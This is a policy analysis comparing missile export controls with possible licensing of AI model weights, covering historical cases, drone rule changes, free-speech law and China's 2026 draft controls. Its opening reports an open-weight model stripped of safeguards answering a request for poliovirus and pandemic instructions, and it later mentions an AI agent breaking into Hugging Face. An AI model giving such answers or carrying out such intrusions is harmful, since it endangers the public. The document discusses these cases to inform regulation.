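Users can sometimes remove a published model's safeguards within minutes. MacCarthy describes a researcher who asked a Chinese open-weight model, stripped of its safeguards, how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered, though this does not show the instructions would have worked. MacCarthy points out that people can also strip safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning or distillation. However, a closed model's provider can watch for such attempts and close the account. Officials who license publication should therefore test a model with its safeguards removed.

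MacCarthy argues that a ban could be enforced, because people mostly get weights from platforms such as Hugging Face, or run them on servers rented from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. This is a reply to the usual objection that nobody could enforce a ban because copies spread around the world within minutes. A ban would push dangerous models onto the dark web, where ordinary companies would not want them.

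This is convincing for ordinary companies and careless criminals but much less convincing for a foreign intelligence service, which needs to download the file only once. The missile regime is mainly meant to keep weapons from states, and a ban enforced after publication would work worst against states. MacCarthy accepts that American law has trouble reaching foreign companies and data centers, and proposes cooperation with China on narrow, shared dangers.

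Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can work, but only at the right chokepoints. The best chokepoint is probably the developer's decision to publish, when there is still one owner to regulate. After publication, a government can order a platform to delete the file, but it can't recall copies users have already downloaded. Chip controls can still limit the scale of misuse by people who have the weights.

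Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* argues that export controls would destroy open access, because developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model. Foreign buyers could still use intermediaries, as they have done with chips, and the controls would do little about misuse inside the United States. The article argues instead for assessing each model and restricting the most dangerous ones to vetted researchers.

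In practice, that proposal is fairly close to a license for publication. It also resembles Category I, because the decision would depend mainly on what the model can do rather than on who wants it. The two sides disagree more about how many models are very dangerous than about whether to restrict such models.

Refusing a license achieves less when comparable models are available elsewhere. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If developers in other countries keep publishing weights, refusing one developer a license may delay the spread of such capabilities by only a few months.

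Refusal also hinders defenders. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face in 2026, the company tried to analyze the attack with hosted models, which rejected the requests because they contained real attack commands. According to Elcomsoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face*, the company then analyzed the attack by running GLM-5.2 on its own computers, without sending the attacker's data to anyone else. Providers could make this less of a problem by approving security teams in advance for less restricted hosted models. But an organization that had not applied before an attack would have to wait for approval when it urgently needed the analysis.

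### Whether weights are protected speech

In the United States, a license requirement for publication might also be unconstitutional. The First Amendment limits restrictions on speech, and courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before publishing. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a license to publish the source code of an encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled in Bernstein's favor in 1999, though the court later withdrew the opinion.

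The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models. By contrast, Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* calls the free-speech objections to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed, "quite weak", though its authors disagreed about whether the bill was a good idea.

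*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) gives a reason to treat weights differently from Bernstein's code. Programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. This seems right for most uses, since people don't read weights to find out what a developer thinks. But researchers study weights to learn how models work, and a scientist who publishes a model for that purpose would have a better First Amendment claim than a company distributing a product.

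*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers the question unsettled but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. American courts have generally required governments that license speech to decide quickly and allow prompt review by a judge, and have often made them justify a refusal.

These protections would conflict with a strong presumption of denial, which puts the burden on the applicant and lets the exporting government make the final decision. If courts treated weights as speech, officials would probably need to show a judge that a particular model had a specific dangerous ability. The conflict is less serious for private exports, because a company that sends weights to one foreign customer is delivering a product more than publishing. The United States might therefore be able to presume denial when a developer wants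 to sell weights to a foreign bank, but be unable to stop the same developer from posting them online.

The missile regime already allows such differences between countries, since its members control technology only as far as their national laws permit. This may leave a few gaps in controls on missile drawings. In an agreement on weights, a single member whose courts protected publication could make the other members' refusals ineffective, because weights published there would be available everywhere.

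## What the missile rule achieved and how it was loosened

The strong presumption of denial is worth copying only if it has kept missiles from spreading, and that is harder to establish than lists of its successes suggest. Spector lists nine achievements of diplomacy based on the MTCR from about 1990 to 2003. In seven, governments gave up missiles or rocket programs, or accepted limits on them. Only two were mainly refusals to sell. Suppliers impeded India's work on long-range rockets in the 1990s, and China decided in 1992 not to send M-11 and M-9 missiles to Pakistan. China apparently did not keep to that decision. Karp writes in *Stemming the Spread of Missiles*, a 2012 review for the regime's 25th anniversary, that China supplied M-11s to Pakistan in 1992 and 1993.

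Spector adds that outside events helped in virtually every case. Some countries got new leaders or safer borders, the Soviet Union collapsed, and many governments wanted closer ties with the West. Judging the rule requires looking at what suppliers refused in particular cases and what else changed at the time.

### The Condor II missile

In the mid-1980s, Argentina, Egypt and Iraq began work on Condor II, a two-stage missile with a planned range of about 1,000 km and a payload of about 500 kg. Argentina had a rocket program, Iraq had money, and a network of European companies sold the partners technology they lacked. Several of these companies were in West Germany and Italy, which helped found the MTCR in 1987. According to Karp, the worst offenders then were West European countries willing to supply large rocket engines to Iraq.

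Under American pressure, the European governments began to cut off the supply. The United States also policed its own exports. In June 1988, American agents arrested a rocket engineer in California who was trying to send Egypt carbon-carbon, a heat-resistant material for nose cones and nozzles.

The joint project ended in 1990, but by then each partner had reasons to leave besides the technology embargo. *Looking Back*, Waheguru Pal Singh Sidhu's twenty-year review of the regime for the Arms Control Association, concludes that Argentina's decision owed at least as much to domestic politics and a safer region as to the embargo. Argentina was also short of money after the hyperinflation of 1989, and its new president wanted good relations with Washington. Egypt was at peace with Israel and received about $2 billion a year in American aid. Iraq left to build its own missiles, and dismantling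 that program took a major war and years of UN inspections.

The refusals probably made Condor II slower and more expensive, which matters most to a government that is running out of money, but they did not change what Iraq wanted. The regime's founding members also had trouble controlling their own companies. When Iraq declared its past weapons programs to the UN in 2002, it named nine American companies, seven British ones and a French one as suppliers of missile technology.

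Suppliers had many chances to stop Condor II because the project needed foreign parts and advice for years. Someone who wants a finished AI model needs to obtain the weights only once, so Condor II is more like a country's attempt to train its own frontier model, which requires it to keep importing chips.

### Rockets in Brazil and South Africa

Brazil was developing military missiles and a satellite launcher called the VLS. In 1989, the French launch company Arianespace offered Brazil its Viking rocket engine technology while competing for a contract to launch Brazilian satellites. The United States objected, and Brazil did not get the technology. The VLS failed in flight in 1997 and 1999, and in 2003 a rocket exploded on the pad and killed 21 people.

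Brazil ended two missile programs in the early 1990s. It had returned to civilian rule in 1985 and was settling its nuclear rivalry with Argentina, so its military had less use for long-range missiles. Karp reports that Brazil joined the MTCR in 1995 after winning access to American technical help for its space launcher. Because the United States had been refusing such help, it could offer it as an incentive, which helped bring Brazil into the regime.

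South Africa got further because it had a willing supplier. With Israeli help, it test-flew a large rocket in 1989, two years after the MTCR began. It abandoned the missile and the related space launcher in 1994. By then it had dismantled its nuclear weapons and was ending apartheid, and the United States had said it would support South Africa's membership only if the launcher program ended. The embargo seems to have mattered less than the change of government and the conditions for membership.

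Some critics see deals like Brazil's as concessions that weaken the rule. Karp considers them essential, because almost every new member joined with its own demands. South Korea joined in 2001 only after getting assurances that it could build missiles within the MTCR's limits and larger rockets for space launch. A government that refuses to export model weights would probably need to offer something too, and reliable access to hosted models is the obvious candidate.

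### India's cryogenic engines

India's case is the clearest example of what a refusal can do, because Russia changed a specific contract. In January 1991, India's space agency ordered rocket engines and the technology to make them from the Soviet agency Glavkosmos. The engines were cryogenic, meaning they burn liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, which are stored at very low temperatures. India wanted them for the upper stage of a launcher that could put heavy satellites into high orbits.

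The United States argued that the deal violated the MTCR's rules and imposed two years of sanctions on both agencies in May 1992. In July 1993, Russia agreed to withhold the technology but still sold India seven finished engines. Russia had just lost its Soviet budget and had much to gain from cooperation with the American space program, which soon brought it $400 million in contracts. The MTCR supplied the rule, but the threat of sanctions and the prospect of American money were much of the reason Russia agreed.

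India first flew its launcher in April 2001 with a Russian upper stage. Its own cryogenic stage failed on its first flight in 2010 and succeeded in January 2014, more than twenty years after Russia withdrew the technology. The difficulty of the work and India's limited budget probably caused some of that delay, but the engineers had to learn by themselves what Russia would have taught them under the contract.

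The refusal affected India's missiles much less. Cryogenic fuel boils away, so an army cannot keep a rocket that uses it ready to launch, and India's Agni missiles use solid fuel. India first tested an Agni in 1989, and by 2012 it was developing one with a range of about 5,000 km. Sidhu argues that the embargoes even helped the missile program's supporters, because officials justified the program partly as a way to make India less vulnerable to embargoes. In 2016 the MTCR admitted India without requiring it to give up its missiles.

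Spector counts India as a success for the MTCR in the 1990s, while Sidhu writes that even its ardent supporters admit it did not significantly slow India's missiles. They disagree partly about which rockets to count. The embargo clearly held back a space launcher, but there is much less evidence that it held back the missiles that worried India's neighbors.

Russia sold the finished engines but withheld the knowledge of how to make them. That compromise would not work for model weights, because a buyer could copy them without learning how the developer trained the model.

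### North Korean sales to Iran and Pakistan

Pakistan and Iran could not buy long-range missiles from MTCR members, so they turned to North Korea, which sold both the Nodong, an enlarged Scud. Pakistan tested a missile based on the Nodong in April 1998, and Iran tested another that July. Pikayev (2001) considers that year's Iranian and North Korean launches a dramatic demonstration that the regime was inadequate.

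The Soviet Union, the main supplier of Scuds in 1987, was outside the agreement. About a dozen countries already had the missiles, and Karp writes that the negotiators had given up on stopping them from spreading further before the regime was announced. North Korea got its first Scuds from Egypt around 1980 and learned to make them. So the technology that most damaged the regime had already spread before the regime began.

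North Korean missile sales fell dramatically after the early 1990s. Joshua Pollack, an analyst whose work Karp summarizes, thinks export controls and the interception of shipments helped, but it mattered more that fewer countries wanted the missiles.

Experts disagree about how much Iran still depended on imports. American officials alleged in diplomatic cables that Chinese-made graphite vanes, which steer a rocket by deflecting its exhaust, were still reaching Iran through North Korea as late as 2010. If Iran could not make those vanes, an embargo on small parts could still hurt its missile program. The missile expert Uzi Rubin replied that Iran's industry had passed the point where export controls could stop it, and that imports now only sped it up. Both accounts could be right, since a country that can make a part badly may still prefer to buy a good one.

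Published model weights have already spread, much as Scuds had by 1987. A new rule for weights could only try to stop the spread of later, more capable models.

### What scholars conclude

The political scientist Dinshaw Mistry is the leading academic skeptic of the regime. In *Beyond the MTCR*, Mistry (2003) argues that it may temporarily weaken a state's determination to build ballistic missiles but cannot prevent it from building them eventually. He compares countries, and the book-length version, Mistry (2015), has chapters on Argentina, Brazil and South Africa; South Korea, Taiwan and Arab states; Israel, India and Pakistan; and North Korea and Iran.

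Case studies can show how a particular refusal affected a program, as they do for India's engines. They are weaker at measuring the effect of the regime as a whole, because there are only about a dozen important cases, and in many of them the embargo, the threat from neighbors and the form of government all changed within a few years. They also tend to miss the programs that governments never started because they expected suppliers to refuse.

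Mistry's remedies include regional missile-free zones, bans on flight tests and what the article calls space service initiatives. The space initiatives would presumably give countries the benefits of space without rockets of their own, much as Speier suggested commercial launches could.

Other assessments are more favorable. The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2003 that many analysts credited the MTCR with keeping many countries from getting beyond Scud technology. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, noted around the same time that most missile programs outside the regime depended on imports to some extent, so cutting off supplies could be very effective.

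Karp goes further and argues that the regime created an international expectation that countries should not spread missiles. Rockets were getting easier to build, so technical barriers alone cannot explain why so many governments gave up missiles. Several of them, including South Korea, kept developing space launchers, which suggests that they could have built large missiles. But the same facts fit Sidhu's view that these governments had lost their reasons for wanting missiles. To tell the two explanations apart, one would need an example of a government that gave up long-range missiles despite still having strong military reasons to build them.

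South Korea's missile restraint did not last. According to CSIS, the United States limited South Korean missiles to a range of 180 km in 1979 and later raised the limit to 300 km. As North Korea's arsenal grew, the United States raised it to 800 km in 2012 and removed it in 2021.

Several counts of countries suggest that missiles spread less than people feared in the 1980s. The first four counts in this table are Karp's and the last two are Spector's.

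| Date | Countries | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s | More than 24 | Moving into long-range rocketry |
| 1987 | About 12 | Owned Soviet Scuds |
| Late 1980s | About 12 | Considering an intercontinental missile |
| 2012 | 4 | Might still develop an intercontinental missile |
| 2018 | 10 | Had both powerful missiles and weapons of mass destruction |
| 2018 | At least 5 | Had powerful missiles but no weapons of mass destruction |

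These numbers do not form a single series, because "considering" a missile is very different from owning one. The only direct comparison is the fall in possible builders of intercontinental missiles from about 12 to four: Iran, North Korea, India and Pakistan. That fall is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that export controls worked. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 12 had an even chance of losing interest without any controls, because of the cost or the end of the Cold War. On average six would remain, and there would be about a 19 percent chance that four or fewer did.

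Denial seems to have delayed missile programs, sometimes for a long time, in countries that depended on imports and were unsure how much they wanted missiles. Karp says much the same, and adds that governments have to use the delay to settle the conflicts that make countries want missiles. For AI, the value of a delay would depend on how defenders used it, for instance whether software makers spent the extra months fixing the flaws that a new model could find.

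### Large drones under a rule for nuclear missiles

The strict rule weakened most for drones. The MTCR's threshold covers unmanned aircraft but not manned ones. An F-16 fighter can carry a nuclear bomb much farther than 300 km, but members have always been free to sell F-16s like other conventional weapons.

The MQ-9 Reaper, an American drone that entered service twenty years after the MTCR began, can carry about 1,700 kg and fly about 1,850 km, far above the threshold. It flies at less than 500 km an hour, and its owners use it mainly for surveillance and for firing small missiles. Under the Guidelines, requests for Reapers still faced the same strong presumption of denial as requests for Scuds, while requests for F-16s did not.

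The United States first tried to change the rule with the other members' consent. It presented a white paper in 2017 and a detailed proposal in March 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS). Under the proposal, drones below a certain speed would have counted as Category II. The proposal also included a way to measure a drone's speed and a definition of "cruise missile", so that cruise missiles would stay under the strict rule. The United States revised the text several times to meet objections but could not get a consensus.

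On 24 July 2020, the Trump administration set the limit at 800 km per hour on its own. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* (Kimball, 2020) lists the Predator, the Reaper and the larger Global Hawk among the drones that could benefit, and reports that American manufacturers had lobbied for years for easier exports. The White House argued that the old standard gave countries outside the regime an unfair advantage and left American allies with inferior equipment. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had been refused large drones by the United States, stood to gain. Senator Bob Menendez called the decision reckless, saying it would send deadly weapons to human rights abusers.

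The speed limit at least had a technical basis. Fast drones are harder to shoot down, and many cruise missiles fly at 800 to 900 km per hour, so the limit roughly separated surveillance drones from cruise missiles. CRS notes that two RAND reports, from 2014 and 2018, had played down the danger that hostile states would convert drones into missiles. But CRS also says it is unclear how the speed limit affects the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and a slow drone can still disperse a chemical or biological agent.

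The Biden administration kept the 2020 policy. In January 2025 it issued a memorandum that gave officials more discretion over exports to certain partners. According to CSIS, the memorandum was broader than the 2020 policy because it applied to every kind of Category I system, including missiles. It left the strong presumption of denial in place, and in late 2025 CSIS could not tell whether officials were making much use of the new discretion.

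### Treating drones as fighter aircraft

On 15 September 2025, the State Department announced that it would review drone exports "similar to how it reviews requests to export manned fighter aircraft". Kuramitsu (2025) reports in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* that the department had told congressional committees on 3 September that the change would help it judge requests faster and open new markets. The strong presumption of denial no longer applies, but each sale still gets a case-by-case review under the general American policy on arms transfers, which takes account of proliferation risks.

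Stone and Catchpole (2025) report in *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* that the change opened the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 drones, which it had requested that spring. The sale could be part of a $142 billion arms deal announced in May. The United Arab Emirates and several countries in Eastern Europe had also struggled to buy the best American drones.

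The Reaper that Saudi Arabia requested is slower than 800 km per hour, so it should have qualified for easier treatment in 2020. The likely reason it did not, according to CSIS, is that the administration had left the State Department's nonproliferation offices to write the detailed guidance, and their process added delays and conditions. The 2020 policy also applied only to a "carefully selected subset" of slow drones. Officials had formally moved these drones to the milder category but still treated requests with much of the old caution until a second decision five years later.

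The 2025 policy also dropped the speed limit that had separated drones from cruise missiles. The MTCR counts cruise missiles as unmanned aircraft, but the announcement apparently did not extend to missiles, so officials now need another way to tell them from drones. This will get harder as armies buy more one-way attack drones, which, like cruise missiles, carry a warhead into the target.

Supporters of the change point out that the United States restricts fighter sales too. In CSIS's panel discussion *MTCR Reform* (2025), Tom Karako, who wrote the think tank's critique of the regime, mentions conditions on human rights, technology protection and physical security. Politics can also hold up a sale. A Saudi purchase of F-35 fighters moved forward in September 2026 but still had to go through Congress, where Morganbesser expected it to face opposition (*Saudi Arabia notches win with F-35 sale*,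 2026).

Under Category I, officials were supposed to refuse a sale unless the buyer made an exceptional case. The new review is still a real one, but officials now weigh the buyer's security needs, the benefit to American industry and the relationship with the buyer's government from the start, as they do with fighters. A wealthy ally will usually do well on all three.

### Further changes in 2026

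The Commerce Department, which licenses civilian drones and some military ones, loosened its own rules twice in 2026. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) allowed companies to send certain drones to close partners under a license exception, with notification and reporting requirements. Mondaq's *BIS Streamlines Licensing Requirements for Certain Civil UAV Exports* explains that some of the newly eligible drones had been under missile technology controls. Companies could also ship some short-endurance drones to many allied countries without a license. Previously, only Britain, Australia and Canada had qualified.

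A second rule took effect on 13 August. CPM Defence Network's *Die USA wollen die Drohnen-Exporte stärken* (2026) reports that it raised one threshold from 30 minutes of flying time to three hours, so drones with less endurance escape the stricter national security controls. The rule also removed a test based on how well a drone copes with gusts of wind, and tightened controls on countries under sanctions or embargoes. According to *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*, by the law firm Steptoe, the government loosened the controls because buyers could now get many of the once-sensitive items anywhere in the world. In the same week, the White House also helped American drone makers at home by putting a 100 percent tariff on many imported drones weighing 25 kg or more.

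These two rules deal mostly with drones smaller than the Reaper, but limits on missiles may be eased next. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reports in *США намерены упростить экспортный контроль за вооружениями* (2026) that a White House strategy published in August leaves open a further easing of American limits on missile technology exports, so that the closest allies can contribute more to common defense. Congress has considered going further, with a bill that CSIS says would end the presumption of denial for NATO members, other major allies and the Five Eyes intelligence partners.

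The order of events since 2018 fits Van Diepen's warning that looser rules for drones could lead to looser rules for missiles. The United States exempted slow drones in 2020, gave officials more discretion to approve missile exports to some partners in January 2025, and exempted faster drones that September. But the earlier steps may not have caused the later ones. The war in Ukraine made armies want more long-range weapons, and American officials would probably have wanted to arm their allies anyway.

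### Whether refusal created rival suppliers

CSIS, which makes the strongest case against the old policy, accepts that the presumption of denial "did tremendous good" in its early decades. It argues that the rule worked then because the United States and its allies were far ahead in technology, a small group of suppliers could focus on particular problems such as Scuds, and missiles were closely linked to nuclear weapons. None of this is true of drones today. When the United States refused to sell, its friends bought from others or built their own, and companies in Turkey, Israel, South Korea and China grew. Chinese sellers do not attach the conditions on use that the United States does, so US refusals may have left more drones in the world under weaker control.

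Kari Bingen, another CSIS expert, said at the panel that the restrictions had pushed South Korea to rely on Russia for space technology. American drone companies also lost foreign revenue that they could have spent on research.

The argument is plausible, but some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. CSIS blames the MTCR for Ukraine flying Turkish Bayraktar drones rather than American ones in February 2022. But the Bayraktar TB2 carries only about 150 kg, which appears to put it in Category II. An American drone of the same size would not have faced the strong presumption of denial, so the rule cannot fully explain why Ukraine bought Turkish drones. Refusal may have helped these industries grow, but it did not create all of them, since Israel was selling drones to the US Navy before the MTCR existed.

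The latest trade figures also suggest that large drones matter less to the market than the debate implies. *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran's went to Russia* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports SIPRI data showing that the United States and Iran accounted for 86 percent of military drone exports over the past few years. As of September 2025, the United States had not been giving or selling large drones to Ukraine, for fear that Russia would capture the technology, so it had apparently become a leading exporter mainly by supplying smaller ones. Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, had argued in 2020 that the policy change would not win back markets from China and Israel, because buyers increasingly wanted small drones that Category I did not cover.

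### The reply from arms control

Stohl's main objection to the 2020 decision, much like Van Diepen's to the January 2025 memorandum, was that other governments would ignore the restraints too. Russia, for example, could decide that a missile is artillery. Such a claim would have some basis, since Karp notes that large guided artillery rockets already do much the same job as short-range ballistic missiles.

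This objection is hard to test. CRS cites reports that China and the United Arab Emirates have exported Category I drones, but questions about the Emirates' sales go back at least to 2018, when an Emirati official denied them. The American reinterpretation cannot have caused any sales that came before it. China has also not simply followed the American lead since then. In October 2026 it tightened its export controls on some riskier drone equipment and eased them for products now common in civilian use, according to the state-run Global Times article *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026).

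The arms-control critics have a stronger case about how the rule was changed. CSIS shows that the old rule fitted drones badly, and many of these critics would probably accept some change. But the United States made the change without agreement and without asking for anything in return. It could have demanded, for example, that other exporters adopt the same conditions on use. After acting alone, it had much less to bargain with.

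The two sides also consider different harms. CSIS asks whether a refused ally will buy a similar drone from someone else, and it often will. Stohl asks what other governments will feel free to sell afterward, which could include things much more dangerous than drones. Sales that each look sensible can still weaken a rule that governments will need later.

### Pressure on a rule for weights

The presumption held up best for items that few countries could make, few companies wanted to sell and few buyers needed for ordinary purposes. Drones gradually came to meet none of these conditions, and the United States made its first exemption in 2020, 33 years after the regime began. Frontier models fail the last two conditions as soon as they are released, because developers want to sell access to them everywhere and most customers want them for everyday work. The 2025 weights rule lasted only four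 months before the next administration announced that it would rescind it, though many of the complaints were about the rule's limits on chips.

A rule for weights would therefore need a way to stop controlling models that have become ordinary. The floor in the 2025 rule would have done this by lifting controls as published models improved. The missile regime can be amended only by consensus, and when the United States could not get a consensus on drones, it reinterpreted the text. If governments agreed in advance on what evidence would move a model to a milder category, a member under commercial pressure would have less excuse to reclassify models alone.

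They would also have to ensure that requests in the milder category still get careful review. The Reaper remained hard to buy for five years after its formal treatment changed because cautious officials ran the process. With weights, the greater danger is hasty approval, because a single mistake could put a model permanently beyond control.

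## Suppliers outside the agreement

One supplier's refusal stops a buyer only if every other supplier refuses too. There appears to be no published figure for how much of the world's missile technology the MTCR's seven founders controlled in 1987, and their share would differ between finished missiles and parts. They had little control over the supply of finished missiles. The Soviet Union was the main supplier of Scuds, and in 1988 it emerged that China had sold Saudi Arabia missiles with a range of more than 2,000 km. But companies in the founding countries made much of the best guidance equipment, heat-resistant material and machinery, which is why the Condor II partners shopped in West Germany and Italy.

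The missile regime's refusals were useful even though some suppliers stayed outside it. If a missile project has to import 50 kinds of part and outside suppliers can provide 45, lacking the other five can still delay it for years. A buyer of model weights needs only one set of files from one supplier. An outside missile supplier also has to build and ship every missile, while a developer that publishes its weights supplies everyone at once. A rule for weights can therefore withstand far fewer outside suppliers than the missile rule could.

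### How members avoid undercutting each other

The no-undercut policy relies on members notifying each other of refusals, so that the next government a buyer approaches knows whom to consult.

Suppose Italy refuses to sell accelerometers to a trading company because Italian officials have linked the company to a missile workshop. If the company then tries to buy them from France, French officials may not know about the workshop until they consult Italy. They can still approve the sale, but they would do so knowing Italy's reasons.

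The practice matters most for Category II items, because governments judge these case by case and can reach different answers. For Category I, every member should presume denial anyway. The practice does not restrain suppliers outside the regime, so a buyer refused by Italy and France could still try North Korea.

Governments could copy this practice for sales of closed weights to a named customer. It would not work for published weights, because there is no particular buyer to refuse. Members would instead have to tell each other before one of their developers published a model above the threshold.

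### China's promises on missiles

China has never joined the MTCR, but it has promised to follow parts of it, usually in return for concessions. In 1992 it pledged to observe the regime's guidelines, and the United States lifted sanctions. In 1994 it promised not to export ground-to-ground missiles that could carry 500 kg for 300 km, and the United States lifted sanctions again. In November 2000 it promised not to help other countries build nuclear-capable ballistic missiles, and American officials agreed to resume licensing satellite launches on Chinese rockets. Less than a year later, the United States sanctioned a Chinese company for helping Pakistan's missile program.

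China published its own missile export regulations in 2002, with a control list much like the MTCR's, and applied to join the regime in 2004. The members never admitted China, so it takes no part in their notices and consultations.

China's 1994 promise covered complete missiles but not parts, and later American complaints were mostly about parts and know-how. Still, China accepted limits written by other countries when it got something in return.

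### Who can supply a model near the frontier

American companies have the best models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, credits American chip controls with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead. Several Chinese developers follow them. Graylin and Rosenwasser place models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and Z.ai at or near the frontier.

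Other countries have much less to supply. The Japanese company Sakana advertises a model called Fugu Ultra as a frontier system free of export-control risk. Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think are both built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, so both countries depend on Alibaba's releases.

Suppliers of near-frontier models are concentrated in two countries, so an agreement among them is easier to imagine than one among missile exporters. But it would achieve little if it left out either country.

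### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers can measure the gap in months by finding when a closed model first reached some level of ability and when an open-weight model matched it. If a closed model passed a test in December and an open one passed it the following May, the lag on that test is five months.

In July, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that Chinese open-weight models lag closed models by four to seven months. It compared open-weight models released in mid-April with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5. According to Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, the figure depends on what the institute measured. The institute has produced two estimates of how fast cyber capabilities double, every 8 months and every 4.7 months. At those rates, a lag of four to seven months means the closed models are between 1.4 and 2.8 times as capable.

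The true gap could be larger than a comparison of public models suggests, because developers hold stronger models than they release. It could also be smaller, because newer Chinese models had already appeared by the time the institute published. RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026) describes Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which came out about two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, as almost as proficient as Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities. But Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in exploiting vulnerabilities, and a model that is good at finding them may still be poor at exploiting them.

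### Chinese releases after the June shutdown

On 13 June, the day after Anthropic switched off its two best models, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT license and advertised it as a model any company could run regardless of borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen. Graylin and Rosenwasser regard both releases as responses to the American order. The timing and advertising may well have been, but training a model takes longer than a day or two, and Z.ai would almost certainly have released GLM-5.2 anyway.

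Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. Uren reports that independent rankings put the model first, second or third, depending on the test, though Moonshot said it still trailed the most powerful closed models. The weights are free to download, but *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) notes that large hosting businesses must negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot's income from hosted access has reportedly tripled since the release.

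Chinese models have also become very popular with developers. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to whichever model a developer chooses, their share rose from under 2 percent in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* puts the Chinese share of downloads from Hugging Face at 41 percent over the past year. Neither figure measures share of the whole market, because OpenRouter's data leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and many people download models they never use.

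### The American debate over Chinese models

Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy director, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List, the trade blacklist that includes Huawei, were both options. Dean Ball, who works for OpenAI, doubted that distillation could explain the performance of Moonshot's Kimi K3. His doubt deserves some weight because OpenAI would benefit if people believed the accusation.

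Sharma reports that by September the administration was also considering an executive order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations signed a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models. Sharma doubts that a ban on downloads would be lawful, and notes that every limit Congress has enacted works through the government's own purchasing, such as an order to remove DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems.

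Putting Moonshot on the Entity List could slow its next model by cutting off its access to American equipment. Liability for hosting would keep Kimi K3 out of many American products but would not affect copies already downloaded abroad. Keeping a foreign model out of the domestic market, like refusing to buy a foreign missile, does not make it harder for others to get.

### What China proposed in October 2026

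China's government also worries about advanced models leaving the country. Starting in June, officials met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss possible limits. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes options ranging from light registration to keeping the most capable future models in China.

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. In an interview with the state news agency Xinhua, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson explained how the AI controls would work.

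| Treatment in the draft | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Export banned | AI that generates and mutates malicious code; models trained on China's "core data" |
| License required | The largest models; AI-assisted discovery of software flaws; technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips |
| License granted more or less automatically | New open-source releases; a restricted model that a company runs on its own cloud abroad |
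| Not controlled | Hosted access through websites, apps and other programs; technology that is already public |

*Beijing's Turn* (Token Runner, 2026) quotes the tests for the largest models from the draft's annex. A model is restricted if it took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or, at the time of export, ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations. The controls would cover such a model's weights and source code, according to *Pékin prépare un contrôle inédit sur l’exportation de ses modèles d’IA* (Saillofest, 2026).

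The first test uses the same number as the 2025 American rule. The ranking test is new. It solves one problem with compute thresholds because it still covers the best models no matter how cheap training becomes. But a model that drops from tenth to eleventh place is just as dangerous as before.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it would meet the second test, but Moonshot has already published it and the draft exempts public technology. Moonshot would need a license to publish a successor of that size. The spokesperson said officials would essentially approve such releases once the company filed the paperwork. For open-weight models, this policy is close to the opposite of a strong presumption of denial.

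The list was still a draft in late October, and the ministries took comments until 15 November, but the duty to register applied at once. The commerce ministry's announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (MOFCOM, 2026), requires companies to register before they export anything on the draft list and to name the recipient, destination, technology, use and expected price. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) cites an account linked to the state broadcaster as saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and could release models openly and license them abroad. *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in the same month.

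Uren predicted in July that the flood of capable open-weight models was coming to an end. So far it has continued, but Chinese officials could now stop it simply by no longer granting the licenses automatically. Their registration records would also give them most of what they would need for a no-undercut arrangement, if they ever wanted one.

### Does refusal hand the market to others?

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that three years of chip controls failed to open a lasting gap and may have pushed China to build a cheaper, self-sufficient industry and give its models away. They add that customers who no longer trust American suppliers will find Chinese ones most easily.

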